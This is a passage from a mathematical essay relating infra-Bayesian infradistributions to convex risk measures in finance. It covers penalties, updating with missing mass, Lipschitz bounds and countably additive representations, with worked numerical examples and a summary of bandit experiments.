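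We can turn a model μ′ with penalty α(μ′) into μ by moving some amount p of probability between states. A payoff differs by at most 1 between any two states, so the move lowers its expected value by at most p. Adding p to the constant makes up for this, whatever the payoff. The formula therefore gives the least constant for μ as the smallest value of α(μ′) + p over all models μ′.

### How much of the penalty remains

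Since some model has penalty 0 and no two models are more than 1 apart, κ(μ) never exceeds 1. Every probability measure now has a finite constant, including those with an infinite penalty. For a coherent risk measure, the penalty is 0 on a closed convex set of models and infinite elsewhere, so κ(μ) is now the total variation distance from μ to that set. For example, if there are two states and the set contains the models that give the first state a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the model that gives it probability 0.9 has the constant 0.3.

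At minimal points, the constant is still the penalty. Suppose μ′ attains the minimum for μ. Then

(μ, κ(μ)) = (μ′, α(μ′)) + (μ − μ′, TV(μ, μ′)),

and the last pair is an sa-measure. If (μ, κ(μ)) is minimal, this pair has to be zero, so μ′ = μ and κ(μ) = α(μ). The same argument applied to the general formula shows that a cash-additive h has only probability measures at its minimal points, although its set now contains measures of every total mass. The pair (0, 1), for example, always belongs to the set, because no payoff has a value above 1. So to recognise a crisp infradistribution in this version, one has to check that b = 0 at the minimal points. The values of κ elsewhere do not settle the matter.

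The entropic functional with two equally likely states shows where κ and α separate. Write q again for the probability of the second state. The distance between two models is then the difference between their values of q, so moving probability costs 1 per unit. The relative entropy α rises more slowly than that near q = 0.5 and more steeply near the ends. Its slope is log(q/(1 − q)), which reaches 1 at q = 0.731 and −1 at q = 0.269. Between these two points, κ equals α. Beyond them, it is cheaper to stop at 0.731 or 0.269 and pay for the remaining distance. For the measure certain of the second state, the penalty is log 2 = 0.693, but the least constant is

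0.111 + (1 − 0.731) = 0.380.

This is also the value of h for a payoff of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. That payoff attains the supremum in the definition of κ when the measure assigns probability 1 to the state where the payoff is 0.

The minimal points are the models with q between 0.269 and 0.731, including the endpoints. These are also the models that are worst for some payoff between 0 and 1. The worst model for f weights each state by e^(−f). Since the payoffs differ by at most 1, the odds between the states are between 1/e and e.

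A wider range of payoffs brings κ closer to α. If payoffs can lie anywhere between 0 and L, moving probability adds L per unit to the penalty, and the cap is L instead of 1. The measure that puts all its probability on one state has the constant 0.566 for L = 2. For L = 10, its constant equals the penalty, 0.693, to three decimal places.

Dividing payoffs between 0 and L by L puts them between 0 and 1, but it also divides the penalty by L. Barrieu and El Karoui study this rescaling as a change in risk tolerance. As L grows, the rescaled risk measure approaches the largest expected loss over all models with a finite penalty, however large. An agent that normalises its utilities must therefore also rescale its penalties, or its beliefs will imply different choices.

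### Functionals that agree between 0 and 1

Because κ and α give the same values to payoffs between 0 and 1, choices among these payoffs cannot determine which of the two is the agent's penalty. The same problem arose earlier for preferences with bounded utility. These preferences have a smallest and a largest penalty, and κ is the smallest. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the penalties must coincide at every model that is the worst one for some payoff strictly inside the range. The largest penalty is infinite outside the closed convex set that these models generate, and finite on that set except possibly at some points on its edge. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) gives a shorter proof of this structure.

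In the entropic example, the largest penalty is the relative entropy for q between 0.269 and 0.731 and infinite outside.

| Probability q of the second state | Smallest penalty κ | Relative entropy α | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.280 | 0.368 | ∞ |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.693 | ∞ |

The three penalties define three functionals on all bounded payoffs. All three functionals assign the value 0.380 to a payoff of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the payoff in the second state is 10 instead, the values are 0.380, 0.693 and 2.80, in order from the smallest penalty to the largest. With the smallest penalty, the worst case puts all probability on the first state, where the penalty is 0.380. The largest penalty excludes any distribution that puts less than 0.269 on the second state.

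Kosoy and Appel choose the largest extension as the canonical one. By the formula for κ, this extension is the infimum of m(f) + b over the minimal points of the restricted set. Suppose an infradistribution on all bounded payoffs agrees with h on payoffs between 0 and 1. At each minimal point (m, b) of the restricted set, the minimum in the formula must occur at m′ = m, so the extension's set contains (m, b). So no extension exceeds the infimum over these points, and the infimum is itself an extension because the minimal points determine h. In general, there is no smallest extension. For example, with one state and h(x) = x, the function min(x, Lx) is an extension for every L ≥ 1, and its value at −1 is −L.

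Some functionals on payoffs between 0 and 1 have no cash-additive extension, even if they assign every constant its own value. With two states, let h(f) be the lower of 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ and 2f₁. Then h(c) = c for every constant c between 0 and 1. But h(0, 0.4) = 0 and h(0.2, 0.6) = 0.4, so adding 0.2 to the payoff in both states raises its value by 0.4. When all bounded payoffs are allowed, h(c) = c for every constant c is enough for cash-additivity. This functional fails that condition because h(−1) = −2.

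A functional h on the restricted payoffs must satisfy h(f + c) = h(f) + c whenever f and f + c both lie between 0 and 1. Ball shows that this condition, together with monotonicity, concavity and continuity along mixtures, gives a representation by penalised probabilities if payoffs take finitely many values. On a finite set of states this covers every payoff, and the same representation then extends h to payoffs outside the interval. In *Niveloids and Their Extensions*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012) characterise which functionals on much more general sets of payoffs have a monotone, cash-additive extension. They describe the financial version of the problem as checking whether a regulator's partly known policy is consistent with a monetary risk measure.

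### Why the theory moved to all bounded payoffs

Kosoy and Appel see advantages in the restricted version. It suits utility functions, and an agent whose utilities always lie between 0 and 1 doesn't need information about values outside that interval. They also mention a class of infradistributions, connected with proper scoring rules, that behaves well only in this version.

The main reason for dropping the restriction to payoffs between 0 and 1 in December was that operations on infradistributions worked better without it. These operations include intersecting the sets of two hypotheses, forming a joint belief about two variables without assuming anything about their dependence, and measuring distances between infradistributions. Appel reports giving up on the restricted version after a month of trying to make the operations work. The change also removed signed measures from the sets, and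 upper completion became just a matter of raising the constant term.

Extending each functional to all bounded payoffs would not have solved the problem, because extending two hypotheses and then taking their union can give a different result from extending their union. Suppose there is one state, h₁(x) = x, and h₂(x) is the lower of 2x and 0.5x + 0.5. Between 0 and 1, h₂ is never below h₁, so the union, which takes the lower value, is x, and its canonical (largest) extension is x everywhere. If we extend h₁ and h₂ first and then take the lower value, the payoff −1 has value −2 instead of −1.

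## What does the constant mean when the total mass is not one?

If an infradistribution's set contains only probability measures, each measure's least constant is its minimal penalty. But the set can also contain measures with total mass less than one, even when payoffs can be any bounded functions, and part of the constant for those measures comes from something other than a penalty.

Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1 for every pair (m, b) with total mass λ, so b ≥ 1 − λ. A measure with total mass 0.75 needs a constant of at least 0.25, however plausible the measure is.

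To set this part of the constant aside, add one extra state in which every payoff equals 1, and put the missing mass 1 − λ on it. The value of the pair then splits into two parts:

m(f) + b = (m(f) + (1 − λ)·1) + (b − (1 − λ)).

The first part is an expected value under a probability measure on the enlarged set of states. The second part is never negative, and it is 0 for at least one pair because h(1) = 1, so it has the form of a penalty. If the mass is 0.75 and the constant is 0.3, 0.25 of the constant is the expected payoff from the extra state and the remaining 0.05 is the penalty.

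### How conditioning removes mass

Conditioning can produce such measures even from a crisp belief. Suppose there are three states, a1, a2 and c, and the agent's belief consists of the probability measures (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0, 0.4). Adding their mixtures would not change any value. The agent observes "not c". The infra-Bayesian update rule also depends on what the agent would have received in c, which is 1 in this example.

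1. *Restrict.* Keep the part of each measure on a1 and a2, and add to its constant what c contributed to the expected payoff. This gives (0.4, 0.4) with the constant 0.2, and (0.6, 0) with the constant 0.4.

2. *Subtract.* The payoff 0 now has the value 0.2, the lower of the two constants. Subtracting it from both leaves constants of 0 and 0.2.

3. *Divide.* The payoff 1 now has the value 0.8 under both pairs. Dividing everything by 0.8 gives the probability measure (0.5, 0.5) with b = 0, and a mass of 0.75 on a1 with b = 0.25.

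The updated functional is therefore

h(f) = min(0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, 0.75f₁ + 0.25).

Both pairs satisfy λ + b = 1, so the constant 0.25 only makes up for missing mass. The agent has no penalties before or after the observation.

The updated functional is not cash-additive. The payoff (0, 0.5) has the value 0.25, but adding 0.5 in both states gives (0.5, 1), whose value is 0.625 and not 0.75. This is reasonable from the point of view before the observation. The additional 0.5 is certain once the agent knows that c did not occur, but beforehand it was a bet on "not c", to which the second measure gave a probability of only 0.6.

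Conditioning each measure separately would keep cash-additivity, but the agent would then abandon its own plans. Before the observation, with 1 in state c either way, the agent prefers (0, 0.5), which is worth 0.4, to a sure 0.1, which is worth 0.28. After the observation, the conditional probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so (0, 0.5) is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent prefers the sure 0.1. Under the infra-Bayesian update, they are worth 0.25 and 0.1, so the agent still prefers (0, 0.5).

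The constants depend on the value the agent assigns to c, even though the evidence is always the same. The last column of the following table gives the proportion of all payoffs with f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1 for which the second measure determines the worst case.

| Value credited to c | First measure: mass, constant | Second measure: mass, constant | Second measure determines h |
|---|---|---|---|
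| 0 | 1.333, 0 | 1, 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.143, 0 | 0.857, 0.143 | 50% |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.5 | 0% |

In every row, the second mass is 0.75 times the first. This is the ratio of the probabilities that the two measures gave to the observation (0.6/0.8). So the ratio of the masses reflects the evidence against the second measure, and the constant reflects the value of c.

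For an agent that doesn't care about the branches it has ruled out, Kosoy and Appel favour giving those branches a value of 1 rather than 0. If they are worth 0, the worst case tends to come from the models that gave the observation a low probability, which the agent now has reason to discount. The last column shows this effect.

A genuine penalty remains after the update. If the second measure had a penalty of 0.1 before the observation and c is worth 1, its constant afterwards is 0.375. Of this, 0.25 makes up for missing mass, and the remaining 0.125 is the old penalty divided by 0.8. The two parts separate this way only when c is worth exactly 1. In the row for 0.5, λ + b is 1.143 for the first measure, even though that measure had no penalty.

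### Missing mass in finance

Some risk measures also need measures with mass below one. A bank sets capital aside today, but its position pays later. When interest rates are uncertain, a sure amount c at the later date may be worth less than c today. In *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007) therefore require only that adding c ≥ 0 to the payoff lowers the required capital by at most c. They call such risk measures cash-subadditive, and prove that each convex one is a worst case over penalised measures with total mass between 0 and 1. Their proof also puts the missing mass on an extra state, but in that state the counterparty defaults and pays nothing. The conditioned functional above is an example with its sign reversed. Because the extra state contributes nothing, the penalty of the measure with mass 0.75 is then the whole constant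 of 0.25. How much of a constant is penalty therefore depends on the payoff assumed for the missing mass. El Karoui and Ravanelli also use a different normalisation, which fixes only the risk of the payoff 0. A known discount factor of 0.9 gives a measure with mass 0.9 and penalty 0, which violates λ + b ≥ 1. Infra-Bayesian normalisation would remove the discount by dividing by 0.9.

### Four readings of the same number

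Föllmer and Weber read the penalty as a judgement about a model. This is the most natural reading if the measures are candidates for the truth, or stress tests that a supervisor chooses.

Maccheroni and colleagues attribute the number to the decision-maker's taste. In their formula, the utility function represents attitudes to risk, and the index c represents attitudes to ambiguity. Lowering any of the index's values, while keeping its minimum at 0, can reduce the value of uncertain options but never raise it, and doesn't change the value of sure amounts. So two people can agree about all the evidence and still have different indices. With the entropic penalty H(μ|P)/γ, for instance, they might share the reference measure P and differ only in γ.

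A third reading needs no doubt about the true probabilities. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin treat μ as a system of prices, so that the payoff f costs μ(f), and compare this price with the agent's own valuation of f. In the present notation, the penalty

α(μ) = sup over f of (h(f) − μ(f))

is the most that the agent can gain by trading at these prices. One of their examples is exponential utility, for which the gain is a multiple of relative entropy.

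Suppose an agent with utility −e^(−x) is certain that two states are equally likely. A claim that pays 1 in the first state costs 0.269, and one that pays 1 in the second costs 0.731. An agent who buys one unit of the first claim gains 0.731 in the first state and loses 0.269 in the second, which is worth 0.111 to this agent. No other trade at these prices is worth more, and 0.111 is also the relative entropy of the prices with respect to the agent's probabilities. The penalty measures how far the prices are from the agent's valuation, even if nobody regards the prices as possible probabilities of the states.

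This reading also explains the bound λ + b ≥ 1. If m is the price system, a sure payoff of 1 costs λ. The agent values it at 1, so trading can gain at least 1 − λ. In the conditioning example, under the second measure, a claim on a1 costs 0.75 and a claim on a2 costs 0. Buying one of each guarantees a payoff of 1 for 0.75, and the gain of 0.25 equals the constant.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin show that for a cash-additive valuation the largest gain is the same however much the agent spends. For other valuations, one also has to maximise over the amount spent. For example, suppose there is one state, a payoff of x is worth h(x) = min(x, 0.5x + 0.5), and each unit of payoff costs 0.75. The agent gains 0.25 by spending 0.75 on a payoff of 1, but gains nothing by spending 1.5 on a payoff of 2, which is worth only 1.5.

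The fourth reading comes from updating. Aryal and colleagues call b the offset and describe it as value that the observation has already settled, namely the expected return on branches that can no longer happen. Here the agent calculates b from the measure, the observation and its utility function, so b is neither an opinion about μ nor a taste.

### One functional with two origins

When the total mass is one, the constant can be either a plausibility penalty or settled value, so we cannot tell from the total mass alone which reading applies.

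Recall the supervisor who gives the neutral model (0.5, 0.5) penalty 0 and the pessimistic model (0.9, 0.1) penalty 1. The corresponding value functional is

h(f) = min(0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ + 1).

An agent with a crisp belief can arrive at the same functional. The agent starts with two additional states, one worth 0 and one worth 1, and its belief consists of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) and (0.45, 0.05, 0, 0.5). It then learns that the true state is one of the first two. Restricting the measures to those two states gives (0.25, 0.25) with constant 0 and (0.45, 0.05) with constant 0.5. The payoff 1 has value 0.5, and dividing by this value gives the two models above, with constants 0 and 1.

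Neither measure had a penalty at the start, and both gave the observation a probability of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to find the pessimistic model less plausible than the neutral one. The pessimistic model's constant is 1 because the branch that the observation ruled out was worth more under that model. The same construction reproduces any finite list of models with finite penalties, if the lowest penalty is 0. Each model gives the observation a probability of 0.5 and puts its remaining probability on a separate state whose value equals that model's penalty.

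So what the constant means depends on how it arose, and can't be read from the formula for h. The payoff (−1, 1), for example, has h equal to 0, but its expected value is −0.8 if the pessimistic model is true. The supervisor has agreed to tolerate this loss. For the agent that made the observation, the other branch was worth 1 and had a probability of 0.5, so the whole plan had an expected payoff of 0.5·(−0.8) + 0.5·1 = 0.1, which is above the 0 that the agent could count on from the start.

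A supervisor can set a penalty for each model once and apply it to every position a bank might hold, but settled value depends on what the agent wanted in the lost branch. If both ruled-out states had been worth 0, the pessimistic model's constant would also have been 0, even with the same probabilities and observation.

### The offset in a working agent

Aryal and colleagues' learning agent uses the constant in this last sense. Its utility function assigns a return to every complete history of actions and observations, including histories that have become impossible, so the agent can calculate what to add to b after each observation. Renormalisation subtracts the lowest constant from all the constants, so only the differences in settled value between models affect the agent's choices.

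The experiments with learning use bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown reward probabilities. A full list of histories would be far too long to store, so for each arm the program stores how often the agent has pulled it, how often it gave a reward, and the weighted hypotheses about its reward probability. It uses these to compute the probability of any branch. To choose an action, the agent computes the worst-case value of each policy in a finite set, which includes some randomised policies, and samples an action from the best one.

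If the belief contains only one pair, renormalisation always returns that pair to mass 1 and constant 0, so the offset has no effect and the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues tested this by running both agents on four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, and the results were identical.

In two other experiments, the agent has nothing to learn. In the first, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses these probabilities anew at each step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same. The second experiment is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind.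 The agent knows the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it does not update its measures.

Updating matters more in the paper's trap bandit. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has prior probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is safe or risky, so it takes the worst case over the two. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability for a risky world. The table gives the results for agents that always choose the action with the highest current value. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to the best policy for the true world.

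| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and avoids the heavy losses of a Bayesian with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution substantially hurts its performance.

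These results are evidence more about worst-case choice than about the offset, because the paper compares the agent only with Bayesian agents, which also differ from it in other ways. A better test would compare it with a worst-case agent that conditions each model separately and discards the settled value. In the three-state example, that agent gave up (0, 0.5) for a sure 0.1, but nobody seems to have measured how often such reversals occur in a bandit problem or how much they reduce the agent's reward.

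## Do the Lipschitz conditions match?

An infradistribution must have a finite Lipschitz constant, while the axioms for a convex risk measure include no such condition. They don't need one. For any payoffs f and g, f ≤ g + ‖f − g‖ in every state, so monotonicity and cash-additivity give

h(f) ≤ h(g + ‖f − g‖) = h(g) + ‖f − g‖.

Exchanging f and g gives |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖, so h has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does ρ = −h. If two positions never differ by more than a million euros, their capital requirements differ by at most a million euros. The proof doesn't use concavity, so the bound holds for Value at Risk too.

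A monotone functional h has Lipschitz constant 1 or less exactly when h(g + c) ≤ h(g) + c for every constant c ≥ 0, which is a weaker condition than cash-additivity. This inequality is El Karoui and Ravanelli's cash-subadditivity with the sign reversed. More generally, h has Lipschitz constant L or less exactly when adding a sure amount c ≥ 0 never raises its value by more than Lc.

### The constant as a total mass

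The Lipschitz constant of h is the supremum of the total masses in the set H. This follows from two bounds in the proof of the duality theorem: h(f) and h(g) differ by at most this supremum times ‖f − g‖, and no total mass in H exceeds the Lipschitz constant. Minimal points are enough to compute the supremum, because raising the constant term of an a-measure leaves its mass unchanged.

Large sure losses reveal this number. An a-measure with total mass λ and constant b gives the payoff −t the value b − λt, so

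−h(−t)/t = sup over (m, b) in H of (λ − b/t).

As t grows, the influence of b disappears and the right-hand side rises to the supremum of λ. For a cash-additive h, −h(−t)/t is always 1. No infradistribution can have a Lipschitz constant below 1, since h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

The supremum need not be a maximum. With one state, let h(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and h(x) = 2x + log(1 − x) for x < 0. The slope is 1 at 0 and approaches 2 as x → −∞, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. But a line with slope 2 would need an infinite constant to stay above the graph, because log(1 − x) grows without bound. The total masses of the minimal points are exactly the numbers in [1, 2).

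### Four functionals

Fix a probability measure μ and consider four ways to value a payoff f. The last one uses the exponential curve that earlier failed to give an infradistribution on one state,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−x))/(1 − e^(−1)).

| h(f) | Value of a sure loss of 10 | Value of a sure gain of 10 | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(f) | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| min(μ(f), μ(f)/2 + 1/2) | −10 | 5.5 | 1 |
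| min(2μ(f), 1) | −20 | 1 | 2 |
| μ(u(f)) | −34,844 | 1.58 | none |

The second functional shows that a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not imply cash-additivity. If an infradistribution h has Lipschitz constant 1, then h(c) = c for every sure amount c between 0 and 1, because h has to rise by 1 over that interval and cannot rise faster than c. Below 0, concavity requires a slope of at least 1 and the Lipschitz condition allows no more, so again h(c) = c. So h(c) can differ from c only for sure amounts above 1, and if it never does, h is cash-additive.

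The third functional comes from the a-measures (2μ, 0) and (0, 1). It is an infradistribution, but its negative is not a capital requirement. The functional gives a sure loss of 1 the value −2, yet adding 1 to the position is enough to raise the value to 0. The smallest amount that makes f acceptable is the expected loss −μ(f), which has Lipschitz constant 1. Every capital requirement that comes from a monotone acceptance rule has Lipschitz constant 1, because it is cash-invariant by construction.

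The fourth functional is the expected utility of an agent with exponential utility. It is finite for every bounded payoff, but the Lipschitz axiom excludes it because the slope of the utility function u is unbounded. The agent's certainty equivalent, −log μ(e^(−f)), ranks all payoffs in the same order, but it is cash-additive and so has Lipschitz constant 1. The agent's preferences can therefore still be represented by a functional that satisfies the Lipschitz axiom.

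### Continuity without the axiom

The fourth functional is still continuous. Delbaen gives a short proof that every finite-valued monotone convex functional on C_b(X) is continuous in the sup norm. The same proof works for a concave functional h. If f and g differ by at most ε in every state, then g lies between f − ε and f + ε. Since h is monotone, h(f) and h(g) both lie between h(f − ε) and h(f + ε). The function a ↦ h(f + a) is concave and finite on the real line, hence continuous, so both bounds approach h(f) as ε goes to 0.

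Concavity even gives a Lipschitz constant for payoffs within a fixed range. Lowering f by a small amount ε reduces h(f) by at most ε times the reduction from lowering f by 1. For payoffs between −r and r, lowering f by 1 reduces h(f) by at most h(r) − h(−r − 1). This number is therefore a Lipschitz constant within the range, but it may grow with r. In the exponential example, changing a sure payoff of 0 by 0.006 changes its value by about 0.01. At a payoff of −5, a change of 0.00004 has the same effect.

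So the axiom adds a single bound for payoffs of every size. On the side of the measures, the difference is whether the bound on total mass depends on the constant term. Delbaen shows that the measures whose penalty is at most some number have bounded total mass. In the present notation, the payoff −1 has the value b − λ under (m, b), and this cannot be below h(−1), so

λ ≤ b − h(−1).

A very large mass is possible, but only with a large constant. With one state and h = u, the least constant is about 10 for a mass of 10 and about 316 for a mass of 100. The line with slope 100 touches the graph at a payoff of about −4.1, and the lines that touch it at worse payoffs are steeper and have larger constants. The Lipschitz axiom instead sets a single limit on the mass that applies whatever the constant is.

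### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Delbaen's argument needs payoffs on both sides of f, and these may not exist when payoffs are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1. With one state, let h(0) = 0 and h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x for 0 < x ≤ 1. This function is increasing, concave and normalised, but it jumps at 0. Every line on or above its graph is at least 0.5 at 0, so the corresponding set would give a value of 0.5 there instead of 0. The restricted version of the theory therefore needs a continuity axiom.

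That axiom is uniform continuity, which means that how close two payoffs must be for their values to be close doesn't depend on the payoffs. Kosoy and Appel call the corresponding property of the set "weak bounded minimals". Boundedness, which limits the total masses of the minimal points, is a stronger condition, equivalent to h being Lipschitz. The constants of the minimal points need no separate bound, because the pair (0, 1) always belongs to the set. If a minimal point had a constant above 1, it would be the sum of (0, 1) and a nonzero a-measure, so it would not be minimal.

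The square root on one state has only the weaker property. It is uniformly continuous, since √x and √y never differ by more than √|x − y|. But the tangent at a point z > 0 is

x/(2√z) + √z/2,

and its slope grows without limit as z approaches 0. The minimal points are the pairs (λ, 1/(4λ)) with λ ≥ 1/2. Their constants come arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so h(0) = 0 holds only as an infimum.

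The square root also has no finite concave extension to negative payoffs. A concave function's slope between −1 and 0 must be at least its slope between 0 and any x > 0, which for the square root is 1/√x. The extension's value at −1 would therefore have to be at most −1/√x for every x > 0, which is impossible because −1/√x decreases without bound as x approaches 0.

In general, a functional h on payoffs between 0 and 1 has a finite, monotone and concave extension to all bounded payoffs exactly when h is Lipschitz. If such an extension exists, the bound for payoffs within a fixed range gives a Lipschitz constant. If h is Lipschitz, its minimal points have bounded mass, and taking the infimum over them gives a finite value for every bounded payoff.

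### Where infra-Bayesianism needs the bound

For cash-additive functionals, the Lipschitz axiom is redundant. Infra-Bayesian theory needs it because several of its basic operations can produce larger Lipschitz constants or combine functionals whose Lipschitz constants have no common bound.

When an agent mixes infinitely many hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel require the average Lipschitz constant under the prior to be finite, because otherwise the mixture can take the value −∞. Suppose that the agent gives prior probability 1/2^i to hypothesis i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that on a space with one state this hypothesis has the functional min(2^i·x, 1). Each hypothesis is an infradistribution with Lipschitz constant 2^i. At x = −1, hypothesis i has the value −2^i and contributes −1 to the weighted sum, so the mixture has the value −∞.

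Between 0 and 1, the same mixture is finite and uniformly continuous. Its value at x = 1/2^k is (k + 1)/2^k, so its slope from the origin is k + 1. This grows without bound as k increases, so the mixture is not Lipschitz. In the restricted version, every mixture of infradistributions is an infradistribution, though not always a bounded one. Uniform limits also preserve uniform continuity, but not the Lipschitz property. For example, the functions min(nx, √x) have Lipschitz constant n and differ from √x by at most 1/(4n), so they converge uniformly to √x, which is not Lipschitz.

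Composing stages multiplies their Lipschitz constants. In a two-stage environment, the second stage's values become the payoff for the first stage, so they have to be bounded. If the first stage produces a natural number n and the second stage has Lipschitz constant n, a sure loss of 1 could have the value −n in the second stage, which is unbounded as n varies. Kosoy and Appel therefore require a common Lipschitz constant for all the second-stage functionals.

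Even if every stage has the same Lipschitz constant, the constant of their composition can grow with the number of stages. For example, applying min(2x, 1) n times gives min(2^n·x, 1), so a sure loss gets worse without limit as n increases. Cash-additive stages keep the constant at 1. Kosoy and Appel assume cash-additivity when they compose infinitely many stages, but they don't know whether it is necessary.

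Updating can raise the Lipschitz constant of a belief that starts out crisp. Suppose an agent has two models of a coin, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.8, and assigns no probabilities to the models. It sees ten heads in a row. If the branches it has ruled out are worth 0, normalisation divides both measures by the smaller probability of this observation, 0.4^10. The first model then has mass 1 and the second has mass 2^10 = 1,024. A sure gain of 1 still has the value 1, but a sure loss of 1 now has the value −1,024, so the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 1,024. If the ruled-out branches are worth 1 instead, the divisor is the larger probability, 0.8^10. The masses are then 1/1,024 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

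A later version of the theory requires every functional to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and relaxes normalisation to h(0) ≥ 0. Conditioning keeps the constant at or below 1 if the agent skips the final division, because restricting a measure to the observed states can only remove mass. This definition excludes the functional min(2μ(f), 1) but still includes every cash-additive infradistribution.

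## When are countably additive probabilities enough?

Every convex risk measure satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but on an infinite state space this does not guarantee that it can be represented by probability measures. On a finite space, the proof separates a payoff from the acceptance set by giving each state a weight. With infinitely many states, a continuous linear functional replaces the weights. For bounded measurable payoffs, this functional is integration against a measure that may be only finitely additive, like the earlier size function on the natural numbers that gives every finite set size 0. As Cheridito and colleagues note, standard duality always gives a representation by finitely additive measures, and one of them always attains the supremum. It is harder to represent the risk measure using only countably additive measures, which also add up correctly over infinite sequences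 of disjoint sets.

### A limit as a risk measure

Let the states be the natural numbers. A Banach limit, LIM, is integration against such a size function, chosen so that the result does not change when the sequence shifts by one place. It equals the ordinary limit if there is one. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has the value 1/2, because the sequence and its shift add up to 1 everywhere. The risk measure

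ρ(f) = −LIM f

is monotone, cash-invariant and linear, so it is even coherent.

Let fₙ pay 1 from state n onward and nothing before. The payoffs fall to 0 in every state, since fₙ pays nothing there once n is large enough. But LIM fₙ = 1, so ρ(fₙ) = −1 for every n, while ρ(0) = 0. Under ρ, the holder of fₙ could withdraw 1 and still have an acceptable position, even if fₙ pays nothing in the first billion states.

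As before, no countably additive probability measure has a finite penalty, because ρ is linear and LIM is not integration against such a measure.

A representation by countably additive measures can also fail when one of them has a finite penalty. Let P give state k the probability 1/2^k, and let ρ(f) be the larger of P(−f) and −LIM f. Then P has penalty 0, and every other countably additive measure has an infinite penalty. A position that loses 1 in every state except the first requires capital of 1, because the limit of the losses is 1. Countably additive measures alone would require only 1/2, the expected loss under P.

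### The theorem with a reference measure

Fix a probability measure P and treat two payoffs as the same if they differ only on a set of P-probability zero. The space of bounded payoffs is then called L^∞(P), and ρ must give equal payoffs equal risk. For a convex risk measure on this space, four conditions are equivalent:

- *Continuity from above:* if fₙ falls to f almost surely, then ρ(fₙ) rises to ρ(f).
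- *The Fatou property:* if the payoffs fₙ have a common bound and converge to f almost surely, then ρ(f) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ).
- *Weak\* lower semicontinuity:* for every c, the set of payoffs with ρ(f) ≤ c is closed in the weak\* topology, the coarsest one in which f ↦ P(Zf) is continuous for every P-integrable function Z.
- *Representation:* ρ(f) is the supremum of μ(−f) − α(μ) over countably additive probability measures μ that give probability zero to every set of P-probability zero.

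In *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property*, Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi credit the coherent case to Freddy Delbaen and the extension to convex risk measures to Föllmer and Schied. The Fatou property rules out −LIM because it would require the risks, which all equal −1, to have a lower limit of at least 0.

The proof goes round in a circle.

1. *Representation implies the Fatou property.* For each μ, bounded convergence gives μ(−fₙ) → μ(−f). Since μ(−fₙ) − α(μ) ≤ ρ(fₙ), it follows that μ(−f) − α(μ) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ). Now take the supremum over μ.

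2. *The Fatou property and continuity from above are equivalent.* If fₙ falls to f, monotonicity gives ρ(fₙ) ≤ ρ(f), and the Fatou property supplies the opposite inequality in the limit. Conversely, if bounded payoffs fₙ converge to f, let gₙ be the supremum of fₙ, fₙ₊₁ and all later payoffs. Then gₙ falls to f and ρ(gₙ) ≤ ρ(fₙ), so ρ(f) = lim ρ(gₙ) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ).

3. *The Fatou property implies weak\* lower semicontinuity.* By cash invariance, it is enough to show that the acceptance set A is weak\* closed. This is harder than it looks, because the Fatou property concerns bounded sequences, whereas a weak\* limit point of A may be out of reach of any sequence in A. The Krein–Šmulian theorem removes the difficulty. It states that a convex set in the dual of a Banach space is weak\* closed if its intersection with every closed ball is. Here L^∞(P) is the dual of L¹(P), the space of P-integrable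 functions, so we need only consider acceptable payoffs with ‖f‖ ≤ r. If a sequence of these converges in L¹(P), a subsequence converges almost surely, and the Fatou property makes the limit acceptable. The set is therefore closed in L¹(P). Since it is convex, it is also weakly closed there, and this makes it weak\* closed in L^∞(P).

4. *Weak\* lower semicontinuity implies representation.* Separate a payoff from A as on a finite space. This time the hyperplane comes from an integrable function Z. Monotonicity makes Z nonnegative, and after rescaling Z is the density of a countably additive probability measure.

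In the third step, convexity allows the passage from sequences to the whole topology. *On the Lebesgue Property of Monotone Convex Functions* (2013) gives the same criterion for any convex subset of L^∞(P): it is weak\* closed exactly when each of its bounded parts is closed under convergence in probability.

### When is there a worst model?

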